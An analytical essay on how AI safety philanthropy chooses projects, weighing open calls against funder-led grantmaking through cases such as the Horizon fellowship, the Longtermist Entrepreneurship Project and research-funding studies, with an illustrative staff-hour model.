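The press took up the argument over agendas when it covered the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy started the technology policy fellowship that Horizon grew out of, and was Horizon's first funder. Horizon trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, Horizon aims to supply government with public servants who understand new technology.

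In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and influential think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the charge as covert influence by an organisation with billionaire backers and ties to leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* also reported that fellows had at times worked on policies that affected the goals of effective altruists, many of whom support limits on exports of advanced chips to China.

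Horizon's defenders reply that lawmakers struggle to keep up with technology and need people who understand it. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. This suggests that Horizon produces public servants, as it set out to do. It doesn't settle the complaint about influence, since a critic who dislikes the fellows' views would object to their staying.

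An open call would not have prevented the criticism either, because Open Philanthropy would still have paid for the fellowship if an outsider had proposed it. With active grantmaking, however, Open Philanthropy both decided that Washington needed this expertise and paid to supply it. The offices that took fellows provided some check on that decision, although an office gives up little by accepting someone whose salary another organisation pays.

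### One large funder

Much of the worry about funder-set agendas is about how few funders there are. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried. By her count, they have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

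A critic's total of this kind can be evidence that money is concentrated, but not that the people who receive it are insincere or that the donors thought of the projects. A group that applied to an open call counts the same towards the $1 billion as a group that a foundation created.

Coefficient Giving largely accepts the point about concentration. In October 2025 it wrote that it and Good Ventures provided a concentrated share of the field's philanthropy, and that other donors could correct their blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to see that technical safety research had become more valuable as AI improved. The separate AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making grants for that research before Coefficient Giving scaled up. Good Ventures also declines to fund some work that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding, and some conservative policy groups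 may not be a good fit for Good Ventures.

Coefficient Giving estimated that it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. If so, good projects were underfunded because they didn't suit one donor. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want less than half their income to come from any single source, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept roughly one more from Good Ventures.

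More donors will not bring more independent judgement if they all take the same advice. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 people who give significant amounts to AI safety. The LTFF is distributing most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that partly addresses this problem by separating donors from evaluators. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides which evaluators to trust and how much. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost. The first round is expected to give away $15 million to $25 million, and its donors include both Tallinn and Moskovitz. One reader of Parikh's post welcomed the arrangement but expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money, because the field is so small.

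## Where the two views part, and what the AI safety record shows

Recruiting founders leaves less time for reading applications, so a funder needs to know which achieves more per hour. Coefficient Giving regards staff time as the main limit on what it can achieve.

### A staff-hour model

A simple model of the choice is:

value per staff hour = chance of success × value if successful × share that would not have happened anyway ÷ hours spent

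The third term adjusts for counterfactual impact. If another donor would probably have paid for the same project, the funder can claim only part of the credit. The table below uses invented numbers, with a successful open-call project worth 1 and a successful new organisation worth 20.

| | Open-call grant | Seeded organisation | Seeded organisation with half the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
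| Value if successful | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Staff hours | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Value per staff hour | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.007 |

On these numbers, an hour spent starting an organisation achieves 40% more than an hour spent on applications. The advantage disappears if the organisation's chance of success falls below about 14%. Few grantmakers could reliably tell a 20% chance from a 10% chance, so two sensible people can reach opposite conclusions about the same proposed organisation.

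The model leaves out the money spent. If the open-call grant costs $50,000 and the new organisation costs $2 million, a million dollars buys 2 units of value through the open call and only 1.4 through the organisation. A funder with plenty of money and few staff would start organisations, while a small funder like the Transformative AI Fund would do better funding applications.

The model also assigns every failure a value of zero, but a clumsy policy campaign could do harm, for instance by making officials unwilling to hear from anyone else on the subject.

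### Two attempts to produce founders

The chance of success depends heavily on whether a funder can find good founders by looking for them. Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, which tried to do this from April 2020 to May 2021. The project aimed to get more organisations working on problems such as AI risk and pandemics, in keeping with longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Open Philanthropy awarded it $680,000, and it used about $300,000 and two years' worth of full-time work.

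The team began with a survey that drew replies from more than 250 people who saw themselves as current or possible founders. Fewer than 25 had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermist work.

In the autumn of 2020 the team ran a ten-week, part-time fellowship for ten people to find and test ideas. Nine finished, some of them in pairs, which left seven teams or individuals who could ask for up to $100,000. Five did so, and three received some kind of offer. Only one person accepted funding, taking $53,000 for six months of research into practical ways to raise productivity and protect people from hazards such as earthquakes and nuclear war.

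The fellowship took about 1,300 hours of staff and adviser time. If the seeded organisation in the model had needed 1,300 hours instead of 200, its value per hour would have been about 0.002, a fifth of the figure for the open call.

The team's next pilot was closer to headhunting. It chose 15 ideas from existing lists, looked for a respected adviser for each, and approached 50 possible founders. About 90% of them replied and 24% applied to lead a project, so capable people were fairly willing to take on someone else's idea. But advisers assessed candidates for only one of the 15 ideas. Advisers lost enthusiasm for some ideas as they discussed them in detail. Other ideas needed more development, or more support than a team unsure of its own future could promise.

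The project closed mainly because its founders left or didn't want to continue alone, though one also doubted its value. They thought matchmaking deserved another try, particularly by a funder, and warned against copying a general startup incubator. One critic objected that they had set the bar too high, since the founders of successful organisations such as GiveWell had often never founded anything before. Leung replied that she had meant only that few people were ready to start a substantial organisation straight away.

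Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, made a second attempt in 2023. Ben Snodin, who led the team, reports that they listed around 300 ideas, seriously considered 19 and looked for founders for four. After eight months and about two and a half person-years of work, one outside team was due to start in January 2024 on a project to prepare talented students for careers in US policy. Rethink Priorities had also begun running an AI advocacy project itself.

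From this experience, Snodin very roughly estimated that five similar people would launch two projects a year. That is 2.5 person-years per project, or about 4,500 hours at 1,800 hours a year. With the model's other numbers unchanged, a new organisation would have to be worth more than 300 times as much as an open-call project to justify that effort, instead of 20 times. A funder can pay an outside incubator to do this work, but then it has to find a good one.

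A large funder could now improve the conditions both teams worked under. Rethink Priorities had about $65,000 to start its outside project, a third of the size of Project Tailwind's smallest awards. It couldn't offer founders much financial security, which Snodin thought might have put off the most experienced candidates. Snodin also listed approaches the team had not tried, including two that Tailwind's pre-seed grants can fund: paying a promising person for a year to explore an area, and choosing the founder first and designing the project around them.

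More money doesn't solve all the problems Snodin met, however. Projects on AI risk often needed founders who already knew the field well and cared about avoiding harm, which ruled out many experienced entrepreneurs. Some ideas, such as a new research agenda, were better suited to an existing organisation. Snodin's team also ran a full founder search for only one project, so its experience is weak evidence of how many good founders a longer search would find.

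### Moving researchers to new topics

Responding to an RFP demands less of people than founding an organisation, because a researcher can stay in the same laboratory and only has to change topic. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic. Myers used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which mostly funds projects that scientists propose themselves but also invites applications on topics it has chosen. For each invitation, he looked at which scientists applied, how close the topic was to their earlier work and how much money the NIH was offering.

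According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), larger budgets attracted more applicants, but a scientist's similarity to the topic mattered far more. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on a scientist's chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), the NIH would have had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to shift a scientist's direction by one standard deviation. Myers considered a shift of that size small in practice.

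But in the published version, Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which might more than make up for the extra cost. In the earlier version, the costs and benefits of the two kinds of funding were about the same. So a funder that names its topics can get good work for its money, but mainly from people already close to those topics.

The funding needed to get researchers to change topic probably differs in AI safety. A biomedical researcher who changes topic may have to replace equipment, retrain staff and give up years of specialised knowledge. Much technical AI safety research uses skills that machine-learning researchers already have, so many of them could switch with less funding. Open Philanthropy's 2025 RFP may therefore have moved more people than a similar NIH invitation would have, but we can't tell how many from the NIH figures. Those figures are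 even less useful for predicting whether someone will leave research to run an organisation.

In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) examined 21 targeted calls run by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018. They used software to measure how closely each scientist's publications matched the text of the call, and compared winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants' research moved towards the call's topic more than non-applicants' research did, but winners' research moved no faster than that of rejected applicants.

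The researchers had expected winners to move further, because they had the money and an obligation to do the work. Writing a proposal may give people ideas and collaborators that they keep whether or not they win. This fits Karnofsky's experience with the professor whose idea came up once GiveWell had shown some interest. Many applicants may also have been turning towards the topic already, and would have continued without the call. Comparing applicants with similar non-applicants reduces this problem but can't remove it, since scientists decide whether to apply.

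If the first explanation is right, a funder can change what people work on by announcing a topic, even if it funds few of the applicants. Active funders would welcome that when the topic is well chosen. Critics of funder-set agendas would point out that the funder also steers the applicants it rejects. But the change may not last. Mancuso and Broström note that, in Myers's data, winners' publications at first closely matched the topic the NIH requested, but moved away from it again after a few years.

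### Projects the funder had not seen

An organisation is worth 20 times as much as an ordinary project only if the funder has picked a gap that matters. Open Philanthropy's effective giving team supports organisations that raise money for highly cost-effective charities, and it usually finds them by approaching them directly. In 2025 it issued its first request for proposals, which tested, more or less by accident, how well the team knew its own field.

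*Reflecting on our Recent Effective Giving RFP* (Basnak, 2025) reports that 40 organisations applied, about as many as the team had predicted, but several were new initiatives the team had never heard of. About half of the applications were good enough for a detailed assessment. The team gave $1,565,333 to 11 applicants, including $20,000 to try out effective giving in Turkey and $26,500 for a volunteer in Poland who raised money through Instagram influencers. Basnak concluded that the process was very helpful for both finding and comparing opportunities.

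The team predicted the number of applications well but had not known about several of the applicants. This and the small overlap between the LTFF's best applicants and Open Philanthropy's support Lowe Lundin's argument that open applications bring in projects nobody would have asked for. But these initiatives already existed or had someone ready to run them, so the RFP could not reveal gaps that no one had tried to fill, which are the gaps Muehlhauser most wants founders to fill. The team also chose the subject in advance, and a broader call might have brought in stranger ideas, or just more weak ones.

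Basnak forecast that the grantees would raise more than $6 million over the following one to two years. After adjusting for where the money would go, she put this at about 4.3 times what they had received. She doesn't say whether the previously unknown applicants were among the 11 winners.

Funders can also mistake a crowded area for a neglected one. At least once, Snodin's team was surprised to find an area crowded after a fairly thorough investigation had suggested it was neglected. The team had ranked its ideas with a scoring model, but Snodin came to think it would have been better to learn what the field's central figures believed, because they had more context. Relying on those people would help a funder avoid duplicating work, but it might also make the funder more likely to share their blind spots.

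The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project also had trouble with ideas. Its team found plenty of lists of ideas, but almost none that were both well developed and broadly supported. Most of the experts they consulted thought the best project to start depended on who was available to start it. If they're right, a grantmaker can't finish designing a project before she knows the founder, and Muehlhauser is wise to let founders rewrite his plans.

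Research funding offers a broader comparison of topics chosen by funders with topics chosen by scientists. Mancuso and Broström describe a study by Carayol and Lanoë of a French funding body, set up in 2005, that ran both open competitions, where scientists chose the topics, and targeted ones, where the funder did. Other scientists cited research from the open competitions more often, but the winners of targeted grants went on to work with a wider range of colleagues. Citations are a poor measure for AI safety, where a funder may want a security tool or a treaty-monitoring device that few academics will cite.

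The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's foundation for work on the long-term future, could have provided a closer comparison. In 2022 it used an open call, grants led by its own staff, and regranting, in which it gave other people budgets to make grants as they saw fit. It compared the three methods in June, when most of the projects had barely started. FTX collapsed that November, before anyone could judge the methods by their results, and the collapse disrupted many of the projects.

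### Large first grants

The record of organisations that began with large grants is hard to interpret, because a first grant doesn't show who had the idea or whether someone else would have paid for it.

Open Philanthropy has helped set up policy institutions since the early days of its AI work. Berger and Oehlsen explain in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that Open Philanthropy was deeply unsure which policies would reduce the risks. It therefore supported institutions that could investigate the question, and let grantees disagree with it and with one another. This is a modest kind of active grantmaking, because the funder only needs to know that a question deserves attention.

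The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. He later worked in the White House and became head of RAND, a much larger policy research organisation. Someone with Matheny's record might have found other money for a similar centre, perhaps later or on a smaller scale. A fair estimate of the grant's counterfactual impact would therefore count only the years gained and the difference in size.

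The origin of the Horizon fellowship is clearer, but even there another funder might eventually have done something similar.

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project provides a small amount of direct evidence on the counterfactual question. In the summer of 2020, Leung advised three existing startups on strategy. The startups rated the sessions very useful, but she stopped because she thought the sessions had mostly brought forward discussions that would have happened anyway. The most promising young organisations she knew of could generally find help elsewhere. A funder that looks for the strongest founders may have the same problem, since the people most likely to succeed often have the most other offers.

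Resolution will be a much larger test. Its $160 million grant is Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety so far. The money is meant to let Geoffrey Irving, who leads the organisation, expand rigorous research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. When Coefficient Giving announced the grant, it didn't say whether the idea for Resolution came from Irving or from its own staff. Irving was already a well-known researcher in the field and might have raised a smaller sum elsewhere, but few other donors could have offered so much at the start. The grant may therefore mainly affect Resolution's size and speed.

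Grants this large also go against the caution that the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project met in 2020, when funders worried that new projects might do harm and preferred short grants with frequent reviews. A large first grant lets an organisation hire people who want secure jobs, but it gives the funder fewer natural occasions to stop funding it. But founders who have worked closely with a funder may be more willing to listen if it advises them to close the organisation.

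The $10 million grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute probably took much less staff time than the model assumes. Even a grantmaker who worked on it eight hours a day for the 12 days between the first conversation and approval would have spent fewer than 100 hours. In the model, cutting the staff time spent on a seeded organisation from 200 hours to 100 doubles its value per hour, to 0.028. Hurrying might make the decision worse, but the chance of success would have to fall by half to cancel the gain.

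The answer depends far more on whether the institute needed this particular funder. Coefficient Giving doesn't say who proposed the institute. If Tsimerman proposed it and other donors were ready to fund it, so that only a tenth of its value depended on Coefficient Giving, the figure would drop to 0.004, less than half the open call's figure.
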